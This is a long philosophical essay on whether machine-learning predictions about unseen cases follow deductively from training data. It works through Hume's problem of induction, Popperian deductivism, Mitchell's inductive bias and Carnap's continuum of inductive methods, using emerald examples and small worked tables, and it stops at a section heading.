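# Whether inductive generalisation requires more than deductive entailment from training data

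## Deduction, induction and what training data can entail

Inductive generalisation means drawing a conclusion about unobserved cases, or about all cases, from observed ones. A gemmologist who has seen many emeralds, all green, expects the next one to be green. A spam filter built from old messages classifies new ones. Most accounts trace the question of what supports such inferences to David Hume, who raised it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in 1748. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* notes, however, that philosophers had debated induction well before Hume, and that the "problem of induction" took its textbook form only in the twentieth century.

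Machine learning is an unusually clean setting for asking whether any conclusion about unseen cases follows from the observed ones by logic alone, because the observed cases are recorded in a file. The answer depends on what "follows from" means and on how we turn the file's contents into premises.

### Entailment

Premises entail a conclusion when it is impossible for all of them to be true and the conclusion false. A single counterexample, a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, is enough to refute a claim of entailment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives the example of a swan named Smoothy. The premises that all swans observed so far have been white and that Smoothy is a swan do not entail that Smoothy is white, because Smoothy could be black, whether or not it actually is.

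Logicians often want a narrower kind of entailment, one that holds in virtue of form alone. "No F is G; some H is G; therefore some H is not F" is valid whatever terms replace the letters. "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, therefore Peter is Greg's cousin" also never leads from truth to falsehood, but only because of what "cousin" means. The wider notion of entailment includes both arguments, so it allows more predictions to follow from data. If a prediction doesn't follow in the wide sense, it doesn't follow in the narrow sense either.

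An entailed conclusion adds no content to its premises, where the content of a statement is the set of possibilities it rules out. If premises entail a conclusion, at least one premise is false in every possibility where the conclusion is false, so the premises already rule out everything the conclusion does. Suppose there are two emeralds, each either green or not, which makes four possibilities. "Both are green" rules out three of them, and "the first is green", which it entails, rules out two of those three. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008) give a numerical version in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, where the content of a statement P is 1 − Pr(P), and Pr(P) is its probability before any evidence comes in. If the four possibilities are equally likely, "both are green" has content 3/4 and "the first is green" has content 1/2. An entailed conclusion is always at least as probable as its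 premises taken together, so its content can never be greater.

The same picture explains why adding premises cannot undo an entailment. A new premise can only rule out possibilities, so a conclusion that held in all the earlier ones still holds in all that remain. Logicians call this property monotony, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) treats its failure as the distinguishing feature of most other reasoning. Monotony holds even when the new premise contradicts the old ones, because no possibilities remain and, in classical logic, the premises then entail every sentence.

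### Ampliative inference

Someone might infer from the premise that all observed emeralds have been green that the next one will be green. The next emerald could be blue without contradicting that premise. The conclusion rules out this possibility and the premise does not, so the conclusion has content that the premise lacks.

Inferences of this sort are ampliative, meaning that their conclusions go beyond what their premises entail. The term comes from the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who divided all reasoning into "explicative" and "amplifiative" (the shorter spelling came later) in an 1878 essay available on Project Gutenberg. He described explicative reasoning as finding some order among the given facts and restating them in a form that might have escaped attention. In amplifiative reasoning, the conclusion concerns different facts, as when someone sees the tide rise *m* times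 and concludes that it will rise the next time.

New information can also easily weaken an ampliative conclusion. Suppose the gemmologist learns that the next stone comes from a seam where a colleague has reported blue emeralds. Her prediction loses much of its support, even though everything she knew before is still true.

Both deductive and inductive arguments can run from the general to the particular or from the particular to the general, so direction does not distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives a deductive example with particular premises and a general conclusion: New York is east of the Mississippi, and so is Delaware; therefore everything that is either New York or Delaware is east of the Mississippi. The premises entail the conclusion because they cover every case it mentions. The emerald inference has a general premise and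 a conclusion about one stone, and it is inductive because the premise does not cover that stone.

### Training, and how data become premises

In machine learning, a model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, people feed it example inputs, compare its outputs with the recorded answers, and change the parameters to reduce the mismatch, usually repeating this many times. They then apply the trained function to new inputs.

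In a toy case, the function is f(x) = wx, with a single parameter w, and the examples pair the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with the labels 2, 4 and 6. If w starts at 1, the outputs are too low, and training raises w until the errors vanish at w = 2. The trained function then returns 8 for the new input 4. Large models have billions of parameters and seldom fit every example exactly, but their training follows the same outline. For a language model, the inputs are stretches of text, the label is the piece of text that came next, and the function returns a probability for each possible next piece.

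Taken as premises, the labelled examples are three statements in the past tense: input 1 had the label 2, input 2 had the label 4, and input 3 had the label 6. These do not entail that input 4 has the label 8. The function g(x) = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) agrees with every example, since the added product is zero at 1, 2 and 3, but it gives 14 for input 4.

There is something about 8 that does follow. The examples together with a complete description of the training procedure, including its starting values and any random choices, entail that the trained function returns 8 for the input 4. But that is a fact about the function. That 8 is the *correct* label is a further claim, and this claim is the inductive generalisation. The two are easy to confuse, because the computer reached 8 by nothing but arithmetic. (Even the premises are weaker than they look. That stone 12 had the label "emerald"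 does not entail that stone 12 was an emerald, since annotators make mistakes.)

One can read a text corpus in two ways, a complication that labelled examples mostly avoid. Read as a record, the corpus entails facts about which strings occurred, such as that "All emeralds are green" appears in a certain textbook, or how often the word "green" comes after the word "are", but nothing about gemstones. If one instead reads it as a body of assertions, it provides those claims and whatever they entail. For example, if the textbook has "All emeralds are green" and a museum catalogue has "The stone in case 4 is an emerald", the two claims entail that the stone in case 4 is green, even if no document contains that sentence and neither writer looked at the stone's colour.

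Some text corpora, taken as sets of assertions, entail many conclusions about unexamined cases. But this supports the view that deduction is enough less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, if a textbook in the corpus makes a general claim about stones, its author presumably reached that claim by induction from a finite number of them, so the inductive step happened before anyone collected the data. Second, the fact that someone wrote a sentence does not entail that it is true, so inferring the claims from a record of what people wrote requires a further premise about the writers' reliability.

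The texts in a large corpus contradict one another, so their claims, taken together as assertions, entail every sentence. The record of who wrote what remains consistent, since two people can write incompatible things. One repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor, is to form the maximal consistent subsets of the claims and see what each entails. Suppose one catalogue describes a stone as a Colombian emerald and another describes it as a Zambian emerald. Every maximal consistent subset keeps one description or the other, so all of them entail that the stone is an emerald, but they don't all entail the same origin. If a third document denies that the stone is an emerald, they no longer all entail that it is one. Because a new premise can remove a conclusion in this way, the repaired relation is not monotone. Reasoning from a contradictory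 corpus therefore lacks one of the characteristic properties of deduction, even where every step inside a subset is deductive.

### Hume's argument

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume allows that past experience gives information that is certain, but only about the precise objects and period it covered. This is very close to treating data as a record. Bread of a certain look has nourished people, but he thinks it plainly does not follow that other bread of that look must do so. He then asks whether any other reasoning could support the inference.

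In the later Stanford entry *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson separates the argument that it could not into eight premises. Applied to the emeralds, they are roughly as follows.

1. Every argument is either demonstrative, resting on reason alone, or probable, resting on experience.
2. The step from observed emeralds to the next one presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones (the Uniformity Principle).
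3. A demonstrative argument establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction.
4. One can deny the Uniformity Principle without contradiction. So there is no demonstrative argument for it.
5. Every probable argument for the principle presupposes the principle.
6. An argument may not presuppose what it is meant to establish. So there is no probable argument for the principle either and, by premise 1, no argument at all.
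7. Without an argument for the principle, no chain of reasoning leads from the observed emeralds to the next.
8. Without such a chain, the inference is unjustified.

Hume supports the fourth premise by pointing out that we can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other way, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. The obvious reply is that trusting past regularities has worked well so far. This is true, but expecting it to keep working is itself extending a past regularity to new cases, which supports the fifth premise.

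"Demonstrative" in Hume's argument means reasoning that makes no appeal to experience, not simply "deductive" reasoning. If it simply meant "deductive", the third premise would be wrong, because, as Henderson points out, a deductive argument can have a conclusion that might have been false, provided its premises might have been false too. The narrower question of entailment can be settled without the Uniformity Principle. All observed emeralds could be green and the next one not, without contradiction, so the observations do not entail the prediction that the next will be green. Hardly anyone disputes this, and attempts to get round it, such as deductivism, add premises to the observations.

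The rest of the argument is more open to attack. Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha and John Norton have all doubted that one principle stands behind every induction. Each induction may rest on some assumption, but it is a fallacy to infer that they all rest on the same one. Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy make their view attractive. If one passenger on a bus is moving north, so are the others, but one passenger's being born on a prime-numbered day of the month is no evidence that the others were. On this view, Hume's circle becomes a regress, in which each assumption needs support from another induction with its own assumption. Philosophers dispute whether a regress is any better than a circle. Either way, induction requires something besides the observations, and what it requires may differ from subject to subject.

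James Van Cleve and David Papineau object to premise 6. An argument that uses induction to show that induction is reliable does not include its conclusion among its premises; it only follows the rule whose reliability is at issue. Such an argument may be acceptable if justification depends on whether a rule is in fact reliable, not on whether its user can prove it. But bad rules can pass the same test. A rule of expecting the opposite of what has mostly happened has mostly failed, so following it leads us to expect that it will now succeed. Papineau concedes that the inductive argument would not persuade a sceptic and claims only a modest value for it, which Henderson describes as a consistency check on beliefs people already hold.

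P. F. Strawson rejected premise 8. He held that calling a particular induction justified means that it meets ordinary inductive standards, and that asking whether induction as a whole is justified is like asking whether a country's entire legal system is legal. Some scholars, including Don Garrett and David Owen, doubt that Hume himself went as far as premise 8. They read him as making a psychological claim that reasoning does not produce inductive beliefs.

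Hume did not conclude that people should stop relying on experience. Only "a fool or madman", he writes, would dispute its authority. Nor does his argument show that the next emerald is unlikely to be green. It leaves open whether reason alone could show that the prediction is *probable*, as various systems of inductive logic have tried to do. Any such system has to accommodate Hume's observation that people trust a hundred similar trials far more than one, although each of the hundred is just like the one. Entailment cannot account for this, because the colour of the next emerald is logically just as open after a hundred green emeralds as after one.

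### Entailed, justified, new

Whether data entail a conclusion, whether somebody has good reason to believe it, and whether it is new are separate questions. Arguments about induction often conflate them.

A claim can be entailed without being justified. A valid argument from false premises can have a false conclusion, and a contradictory corpus entails claims that no one has any reason to believe. On most views, it is also reasonable for the gemmologist to expect a green stone, even though the evidence does not entail one. Explaining what caused a belief does not justify it either. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Bertrand Russell separated the fact that repetition *causes* expectations from the question whether it gives any reasonable ground for them. Similarly, the adjustment of w in the toy model explains why the function returns 8, but by itself gives no reason to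 think that 8 is the right label.

Newness is the hardest of the three to define. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that Pythagoras's theorem adds nothing to the postulates of geometry, though it may be "psychologically new" to someone who had not noticed that they contained it. D'Agostino and Floridi find it odd to treat a conclusion as information the reasoner had all along, because it can be hard to work out what premises entail. No mechanical procedure can settle, for every argument in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether the premises entail the conclusion. Even for the much simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not", there is probably no procedure that is fast in every case. They also point out that some valid arguments require temporary assumptions that the premises do not supply. Someone who knows only that a stone is either Colombian or Zambian, and that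 the stones from both places are green, may suppose first that it is Colombian and then that it is Zambian, and conclude each time that it is green. On their account, such assumptions make a deduction informative, although its conclusion rules out no possibility that the premises had left open.

A conclusion can also appear in the training data without being entailed by the observations. "The next emerald will be green" may appear word for word in a thousand documents, but the observed emeralds still do not entail it, because it is about an emerald nobody has seen. Searching a training corpus for a model's output therefore does not settle whether the output goes beyond the data, since a sentence that is missing from the corpus may also follow deductively from two sentences in it.

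## Turning induction into deduction by adding premises

Even if every observed emerald is green, it does not follow that the next one will be, but one extra premise makes the argument valid. If all emeralds have the same colour and one of them is green, then the next one is green. Deductivists think that people who seem to reason inductively are really giving deductive arguments of this kind with a premise left unstated, which logicians call enthymemes.

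### Supplying the missing premise

Everyday arguments often leave premises unstated, and nobody invents a special logic for them. Alan Musgrave, a longtime defender of deductivism, gives the example "American cars are better than Japanese cars, therefore Cadillacs are better than Japanese cars" in *Popper and Hypothetico-deductivism*. Adding the premise that Cadillacs are American is simpler than calling this a valid inference of "automobile logic". Similarly, "Herbert is a bachelor, therefore he is unhappy" needs the premise that bachelors are unhappy, and stating that premise makes it clear where to object. Musgrave thinks we have no more need of an inductive logic than of an automobile logic.

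John Stuart Mill had considered a similar reconstruction in *A System of Logic* (1843). He held that one can turn any induction into a syllogism by adding a major premise, and that the ultimate major premise of all inductions is that the course of nature is uniform. But he did not think this premise proved anything by itself, because he believed people had learned it by induction from many narrower regularities. He also treated general statements as rules for inferring some particular cases from others, whereas Musgrave treats them as premises.

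The uniformity of nature is hard to state at the right strength. If it means only that gemstones show some regularity, the argument about emeralds is still invalid, because the regularity might connect colour with size or with the mine a stone came from. David Miller, in *Machine Guessing*, argues that the premise must at least be that a regularity connects some type of event on a definite list with some type of outcome on another. If the premise means that whatever is true of all observed cases is true of all cases, the argument is valid but the premise is false, since it would have let Europeans who had seen only white swans deduce that there were no black ones.

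The premise "All emeralds have the same colour" avoids both faults, but it is a claim about emeralds, not about nature in general. It also lets us deduce that all emeralds are green from a single green emerald, so another ninety-nine add nothing to the deduction. A deductivist who agrees with Hume that a hundred trials are worth more than one has to give the other ninety-nine a different role, such as testing the premise.

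Any argument from P to C becomes valid if we add the premise "if P, then C", and no weaker premise would be enough. So every inductive argument, however bad, can be made deductively valid. For example, if we observe that all emeralds so far have been green and add the premise "if all observed emeralds have been green, the next will be blue", we can validly deduce that the next emerald will be blue. Whether the resulting argument is any good depends on whether the added premise is true and whether anyone has reason to believe it.

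In *How To Do Without Inductive Logic*, Musgrave (1999) draws the missing premises from general principles about reasonable belief. One such argument might run: it is reasonable to believe a hypothesis that has survived serious criticism; "All emeralds are green" has survived serious criticism; so it is reasonable to believe that all emeralds are green. He holds that some such arguments are sound (valid, with true premises) and that this solves the problem of induction. He rejects a proposal by Robert Pargetter and John Bigelow to treat the principles as true by virtue of meaning, which he thinks would trivialise the problem.

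However, the conclusion is now about believing something rather than about emeralds, so it could be true even if the next emerald is blue. Musgrave accepts this. In *Responses* (2006), he distinguishes a reason for believing a claim from a reason for the claim itself, and says that a failed attempt to refute a claim provides only a reason for believing it. His argument therefore concerns justification and does not make the observations entail the prediction.

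### Conjecture and refutation

Karl Popper's deductivism is more radical, because it does without the missing premise. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Popper considers what kind of "principle of induction" could make inductive inferences logically acceptable. The principle could not be a truth of logic, because then inductions would already be deductions. So one can deny it without contradiction, and anyone who accepts it needs a reason. If the reason comes from experience, then the principle, itself a universal statement, needs an induction to support it. That induction needs a higher-order principle, and so on without end. Popper thinks claiming only *probable* truth for inductive conclusions leads to the same regress, since the claim of probability would need a principle too.

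Popper argues instead that scientists guess. How they arrive at a hypothesis is a matter for psychology, and logic applies only afterwards. They deduce predictions from the hypothesis and other statements they already accept, preferably predictions that current theory contradicts or at least does not entail. Then they compare the predictions with what happens. One blue emerald refutes "All emeralds are green", while no number of green emeralds entails it. Popper calls a hypothesis "corroborated" if it has withstood severe tests and no better theory has replaced it. He does not mean that it is true or even probable.

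Even refutation takes more than deductive logic. A prediction follows from several statements together, so when it fails, logic shows only that at least one of them is false if the observation report is true. The report may also be mistaken. *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020) explains that Popper required a revision to solve some further problem besides removing the inconsistency, and ideally to yield new predictions that survive testing. This requirement is sensible, but it does not follow from deductive logic.

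Wesley Salmon raised a more serious difficulty about the hypotheses that *survive*. His *Rational Prediction* (1981) describes a physicist on an aeroplane who bet a stewardess that a child's helium balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated. It did, which refuted the theory that everything free to move in the cabin moves towards the back. But the physicist had to choose a prediction before the plane moved, when many generalisations that disagreed about the balloon were compatible with everything anyone had observed. In the same way, the three examples in the toy model refute neither f(x) = 2x nor the cubic g(x).

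Popper advises us to prefer the best corroborated theory, but he also insists that corroboration is only a report on past performance and that nobody can use it to predict future performance. Salmon argues that if past success is a reason to expect a theory's next prediction to be true, then Popper is relying on induction after all. If it is not, then corroboration gives no reason to prefer one surviving theory to another when something depends on the prediction. For example, the scientists who built the first nuclear reactor, under the stands of a stadium in Chicago, had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction.

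John Watkins replied on Popper's behalf that somebody forced to choose between two hypotheses should take the better corroborated one, because there is no other basis for choosing. Salmon answered that there are many others, such as a coin toss or the number of characters in each hypothesis. If Watkins means that there is no other *rational* basis, he has assumed that corroboration is a rational basis, which is the point in dispute.

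Popper held that we should not rely on any theory, but that it is rational to prefer the best tested one as a basis for action, because nothing is more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon points out that if all methods of prediction are equally unfounded, as a sceptic holds, then nothing is more rational than trusting fortune cookies. Popper also argued that critics of a practical proposal will use the best tested theories, because it is rational to adopt critical methods that have themselves withstood criticism. But a method's record of withstanding criticism is also a fact about the past.

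Salmon concedes that statements about corroboration entail nothing about the future. He objects to the *directive* to base practical predictions on the best corroborated theory, because it greatly affects what people predict and Popper has not defended it. He suspects that Popper's confidence in it came from his realism, which included a belief that the world contains regularities. The blog post *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010) replies that realism is a conjecture like any other, which we should keep as long as it withstands criticism. This is consistent with what Popper says elsewhere, but it does not help with the balloon, because the physicist cannot infer which regularities exist from the conjecture that some do.

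Later Popperians have answered in two incompatible ways. Miller rejects the demand for a reason altogether. He holds that neither conjectures nor refutations are justified, and that rationality does not require them to be. Musgrave's *How Popper [Might Have] Solved the Problem of Induction* (2004) also denies that Popper smuggled in induction, arguing that the charge assumes it is reasonable to believe only what one can justify. But Musgrave thinks Miller's kind of position goes too far. He quotes Volker Gadenne, who says that if we give up every kind of justification, believing a claim is no better than believing its negation. Musgrave therefore keeps the principle that surviving criticism makes it reasonable to believe a hypothesis.

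Miller's position is consistent, but it leaves the physicist with no reason to expect the balloon to move forward, and most people think he had one. Musgrave's principle gives Salmon the directive he asked for, but does not explain why people who follow it should predict correctly more often than people who trust fortune cookies. Norton (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, concludes that the anti-inductivist project was bound to fail because science cannot do without induction. At the least, deduction from the observations did not select the physicist's theory from among those the observations had not ruled out.

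### Inductive bias as a missing premise

We can often write down a learning algorithm's missing premise exactly. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined inductive bias, which he called "bias", as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, other than consistency with the training examples. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition in their survey of the subject.

Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) turns this preference into a set of statements. Let D be the training examples, x a new input, and L(x, D) the label that the learner L assigns to x after training on D. The inductive bias of L is any minimal set of assertions B such that, for every target function and every set D of examples of it,

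for all x: (B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ L(x, D).

The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows deductively from the left. Riddle (1999) gives the same definition in lecture notes on concept learning. B is minimal in that it contains only what is needed for the entailments. The definition is of interest only if L(x, D) stands for the claim that x actually has that label, not merely that the learner will output it.

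In the toy model f(x) = wx, B is the assertion that every label is the same multiple of its input. B and the example that input 1 has label 2 together entail that input 4 has label 8.

A slightly larger example shows how much B settles. Suppose each input has three attributes, each 0 or 1, so there are eight possible inputs. The learner knows that 111 and 101 are positive and that 000 and 011 are negative. It assumes that the target is a conjunction of attribute values, such as "the first attribute is 1 and the third is 1". We can write this as 1?1, where the question mark means the second attribute does not matter.

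The two positive examples differ in the second attribute, so the conjunction cannot constrain it. Both have 1 in the first and third places, so the conjunction cannot require a 0 in either. This leaves 1?1, 1??, ??1 and ???. The negative example 000 rules out ???, which makes every input positive. The other negative example, 011, rules out ??1, so two hypotheses remain, 1?1 and 1??.

| Input | Training label | Under 1?1 | Under 1?? |
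|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | positive | positive | positive |
| 101 | positive | positive | positive |
| 000 | negative | negative | negative |
| 011 | negative | negative | negative |
| 001 | none | negative | negative |
| 010 | none | negative | negative |
| 100 | none | negative | positive |
| 110 | none | negative | positive |

The survivors agree that 001 and 010 are negative, so B and D together entail these two labels. They disagree about 100 and 110, which remain open. A cautious learner can keep all the surviving hypotheses and label a new input only when they agree. Mitchell's candidate-elimination algorithm does this, and its inductive bias, as Riddle states it, is just the assertion that the target lies in the given hypothesis class. (A hypothesis class is the set of functions from which a learning method may choose its answer.)

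Without the assumption about conjunctions, the four examples don't determine the label of any of the other four inputs. Each of these could be positive or negative, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 labellings fit the data. Any one unseen input is positive in eight of them and negative in the other eight. This is true of both 001 and 100, although adding the assumption determines the label of 001 but not of 100.

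B and D each rule out most of the 2⁸ = 256 ways to label eight inputs. The data, D, exclude 240 labellings and leave 16. B excludes 228 before the learner has seen any examples and leaves 28. Of these, 27 come from patterns such as 1?1, with 0, 1 or a question mark in each place, and one comes from a conjunction that nothing satisfies because it requires the same attribute to be both 0 and 1. Together, B and D leave two labellings.

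Many learners are less cautious and label every input. One such learner always adopts the narrowest conjunction compatible with the examples. From the four examples above it chooses 1?1, so it labels 100 and 110 negative. Its bias is harder to express as a fixed premise. After seeing only that 111 is positive, the learner adopts 111 itself and labels 101 negative. When it later sees that 101 is positive, it moves to 1?1 and keeps making predictions. If B and the first example had entailed that 101 is negative, together they would contradict the second example. Because entailment is monotone, further examples could not remove the contradiction, and every later prediction would follow from B and the examples only because everything follows from a contradiction.

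One can avoid this by letting the premise refer to the examples, so that an input is negative unless the examples so far and the assumption about conjunctions together entail that it is positive. What the premise implies about the inputs then changes with each new example. It works more like a rule for drawing conclusions than a fact about the inputs, and Mill's view of generalisations as rules describes this learner better than Musgrave's does. Gordon and desJardins likewise count procedural biases as well as those that come from how hypotheses are represented, so a learner's bias need not be a written statement.

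### Where the premise comes from

In the example, D and B together entail that 001 is negative. But D alone does not entail B, because 14 of the 16 labellings that fit the data are not conjunctions. Suppose the true rule is that an input is positive exactly when either its first attribute is 1, or its second is 0 and its third is 1. This rule fits all four examples and makes 001 positive. The learner has then reasoned validly from true data but deduced a false label, because B is false.

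Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, identify this as a basic difficulty of such methods. If a learner's hypothesis language is unsuitable, the learner may be unable to describe the target, and so cannot learn it. More data can expose the fault. Once the learner sees that 001 is positive, no conjunction fits all the examples, and B is refuted. This is Popper's asymmetry again, since D can contradict B but cannot entail it.

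Utgoff and Mitchell suggest extending the language automatically, using several sources of knowledge to identify plausible extensions. These sources are needed because any assumption that yields predictions must exclude some labelling that the data allow, and so may be false. If the hypothesis class contains all 256 labellings, the assumption that the target belongs to it must be true, but it doesn't determine the label of any unseen input.

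The example therefore supports deductivism in one respect, since we can usefully analyse a prediction into data, an assumption and a valid deduction. The analysis shows which assumption someone must deny if they accept the data but reject the prediction, and it separates the inputs that the assumption settles from those it leaves open. But it makes the prediction no safer. All the risk moves from the ampliative inference to B, and Hume's question about the inference now applies to B.

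A natural defence of B is that it has a good record. Suppose the learner has solved fifty earlier problems with the same three attributes, and the target was a conjunction every time. Engineers do choose hypothesis classes for reasons like this, and the reasons are often good, but the record does not entail that the fifty-first target is a conjunction. If we pool all the problems into one training set, with the problem number as an extra attribute of each input, the fifty earlier problems add labelled examples, but the four unlabelled inputs of the fifty-first still have 16 possible labellings. To get from the record to B, we need another assumption, B′, such as that all problems from this source have targets of the same kind. If B′ rests on experience with other sources, it needs a B″. This is the regress that Popper described for a principle of induction, with particular assumptions in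 place of one general principle.

If data alone must support each assumption, the regress never ends, and any assumption that stops it is one the data did not supply. This does not show that B is false or unreasonable to use. Popperians are content with this result. Miller holds that a method that goes beyond deduction applies procedures somebody has guessed to be suitable, so the success of learning machines changes nothing about the problem of induction. Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, draws a less negative lesson, crediting Hume with discovering that a sound inductive inference needs, besides the data, at least one independent assumption that gives some of the remaining possibilities more weight than others. Logic can show that the inference is sound given that assumption, but it cannot justify the assumption.

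Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, apply a similar idea to learning algorithms. They argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class, and that we can reasonably expect such a method only to do as well as possible relative to the class it is given. By this standard, the learner in the example worked correctly when it labelled 001 negative. If 001 is actually positive, whoever chose conjunctions as the hypothesis class made the mistake.

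## Probability as partial entailment: Carnap's inductive logic and the Popper-Miller argument

Hume's argument left open whether reason alone could show that the next emerald will *probably* be green. The observed green emeralds do not entail that the next one will be green, but they might support that conclusion to some degree, and logic might determine the degree just as it determines what entails what. *Probability and Induction* (Psillos and Stergiou 2024) discusses two philosophers who treated probability as the logic of induction, John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap. Carnap worked out the idea in detail in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

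If Carnap's project had succeeded, it would have stopped the regress that Popper thought affected even claims of probable truth. If logic alone determines that certain evidence about emeralds supports a prediction to degree 3/4, then the statement that it does is not a claim about what emeralds are like, and nobody has to observe any emeralds to establish it.

### Weighing possibilities

Evidence entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every possibility that the evidence leaves open. Partial entailment replaces "every possibility" with "a certain share of the possibilities". To measure the share, we give each possibility a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The degree to which evidence e supports a hypothesis h is then

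p(h | e) = p(h and e) / p(e),

where p(h) is the total weight of the possibilities in which h is true. This is the ordinary definition of conditional probability. If e has positive weight, p(h | e) is 1 when e entails h and 0 when e contradicts h. The weights form a prior, a probability distribution that someone fixes before seeing the data.

Eagle (2023) points out in *Probability and Inductive Logic* that formal consequence lets us exclude hypotheses inconsistent with the evidence but gives no grounds for favouring any of the others. In Carnap's system the weights provide those grounds, so whether induction rests on logic alone depends on whether logic can determine the weights.

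Suppose there are three emeralds, each either green (G) or not green (N). Carnap called a complete description of all three a state description, and there are eight of these, from GGG to NNN. The obvious choice is to give each a weight of 1/8, since there is no logical reason to prefer any of them. If the first two emeralds are green, only GGG and GGN remain. These have equal weights, so the probability that the third emerald is green is 1/2, the same as before any were observed.

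In *Gruesome predictions*, Neth (2026) considers a hundred emeralds, 99 of which have been observed to be green. If every state description has equal weight, the last emerald still has a probability of 1/2 of being green. Neth credits George Boole with first noticing this in 1854. The equal weighting amounts to assuming that the colours are like independent tosses of a fair coin. Similarly, if the learner in the previous section gave equal weight to the 16 labellings that fitted its examples, each unseen input would have a probability of 1/2 of being positive.

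Carnap also considered structure descriptions, which specify how many emeralds are green but not which ones. Here there are four: three green, two green, one green and none green. If we give each structure description a weight of 1/4 and divide that weight equally among the state descriptions it covers, not all state descriptions get the same weight.

| State descriptions | Weight of each, with equal states | Weight of each, with equal structures |
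|---|---|---|
| GGG | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| GGN, GNG, NGG | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| GNN, NGN, NNG | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| NNN | 1/8 | 1/4 |

After two green emeralds, the remaining possibilities are GGG and GGN, as before, but GGG now has three times the weight. The probability that the third emerald is green is 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), which is 3/4. It was 1/2 at the start and 2/3 after one green emerald, so confidence grows with repetition, as Hume noticed it does in people.

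The observations and everything they entail are the same under both weightings. The second learner expects a green stone only because her prior, an inductive bias expressed as numbers, favoured uniform sequences from the start. Neth finds something "a bit alien" in this, because such a learner's prior already contains her response to each possible observation, so she does not make up her mind after seeing the evidence.

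In 1950 Carnap preferred to give structures equal weight, and this does produce more sensible predictions. But we can defend either weighting as treating all the alternatives alike. An appeal to equal treatment cannot decide between them, because the two weightings use different sets of alternatives.

### The continuum of inductive methods

Carnap went on to place both weightings in a family of rules, which he called a continuum of inductive methods. Suppose we have observed n things, which fall into k kinds, and n_i of them belong to kind i. The probability that the next one belongs to kind i is

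(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ),

where λ is a number from zero upwards. We can read λ as a number of imaginary observations, spread evenly over the k kinds and added to the real ones. When λ is small, the observed frequency soon dominates the prediction. When it is large, the prediction stays near 1/k for a long time.

Each emerald is either green or not, so k is 2. After two green emeralds, setting λ = 2 gives (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4, the same result as giving all structures equal probability. As λ grows without limit, the rule approaches the result of giving all states equal probability. When λ = 0, the prediction equals the observed frequency. The table gives the probability that the next emerald is green when all those so far have been.

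| Green emeralds so far | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 | λ without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.583 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.955 | 0.917 | 0.750 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.955 | 0.5 |

The λ = 2 column is Laplace's rule of succession, which predates Carnap and gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial will succeed after n successes in n trials. Laplace counted 1,826,213 days of recorded history and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again. He added that the odds would be far greater for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons. The λ = 1 column follows from a prior that the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys recommended in 1946. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, object that the priors behind the two columns give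 different answers on the same data, though both are supposed to express ignorance.

Both ends of Carnap's continuum are easy to criticise. With λ = 0, observing one green emerald makes it certain that the next is green, although the observation does not entail this. With λ infinite, observations never change the probability that the next emerald is green. Every value in between gives consistent probabilities, assigning 1 to whatever the evidence entails and 0 to whatever it contradicts. Someone who uses λ = 10 rather than λ = 2 therefore makes no mistake about entailment.

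We might instead choose the λ that predicts best. Suppose a fixed share r of emeralds is green and we draw them independently. The λ that minimises the expected squared error in our estimate of r is

r(1 − r) / (r − 1/2)²,

however many emeralds we draw. If 90 per cent of emeralds are green, the best λ is about 0.56. If 60 per cent are, it is 24. If all of them are green, it is 0. So to pick the best λ we would already have to know the share of green emeralds, which is what we were trying to find out. Experience with other gemstones could suggest a value, but only for someone who assumes that emeralds resemble them in this respect.

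Every rule in the family also assumes exchangeability, meaning that its predictions depend on how many emeralds of each kind have been observed and not on their order. In Neth's example, the stones strictly alternate between green and blue. After ten stones, every λ above zero gives a probability of (5 + λ/2)/(10 + λ) = 1/2 that the next is green, and after a thousand stones the probability is still 1/2. Most people would have noticed the pattern long before then. Some priors can learn such patterns, but they lie outside Carnap's continuum.

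The probability also depends on how many kinds our vocabulary distinguishes, even when the evidence is the same. If we divide stones into green, blue and other, and keep λ equal to k, then after two green stones, the probability that the next is green is (2 + 1)/(2 + 3) = 3/5. It was 3/4 when we divided them only into green and not green.

Carnap's project still has defenders. In *A Conception of Inductive Logic*, Maher treats inductive logic as a way of making an everyday concept of probability precise. He defines a conditional probability function and argues that the common charge of arbitrariness does not apply to his approach. Although a definition cannot be false, the gemmologist deciding whether to bet on a green stone still needs a reason to bet according to Maher's function rather than another. Eagle, who also defends a probabilistic inductive logic, regards identifying and justifying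 the right starting point as the most significant obstacle to any such approach.

### Laws with no probability

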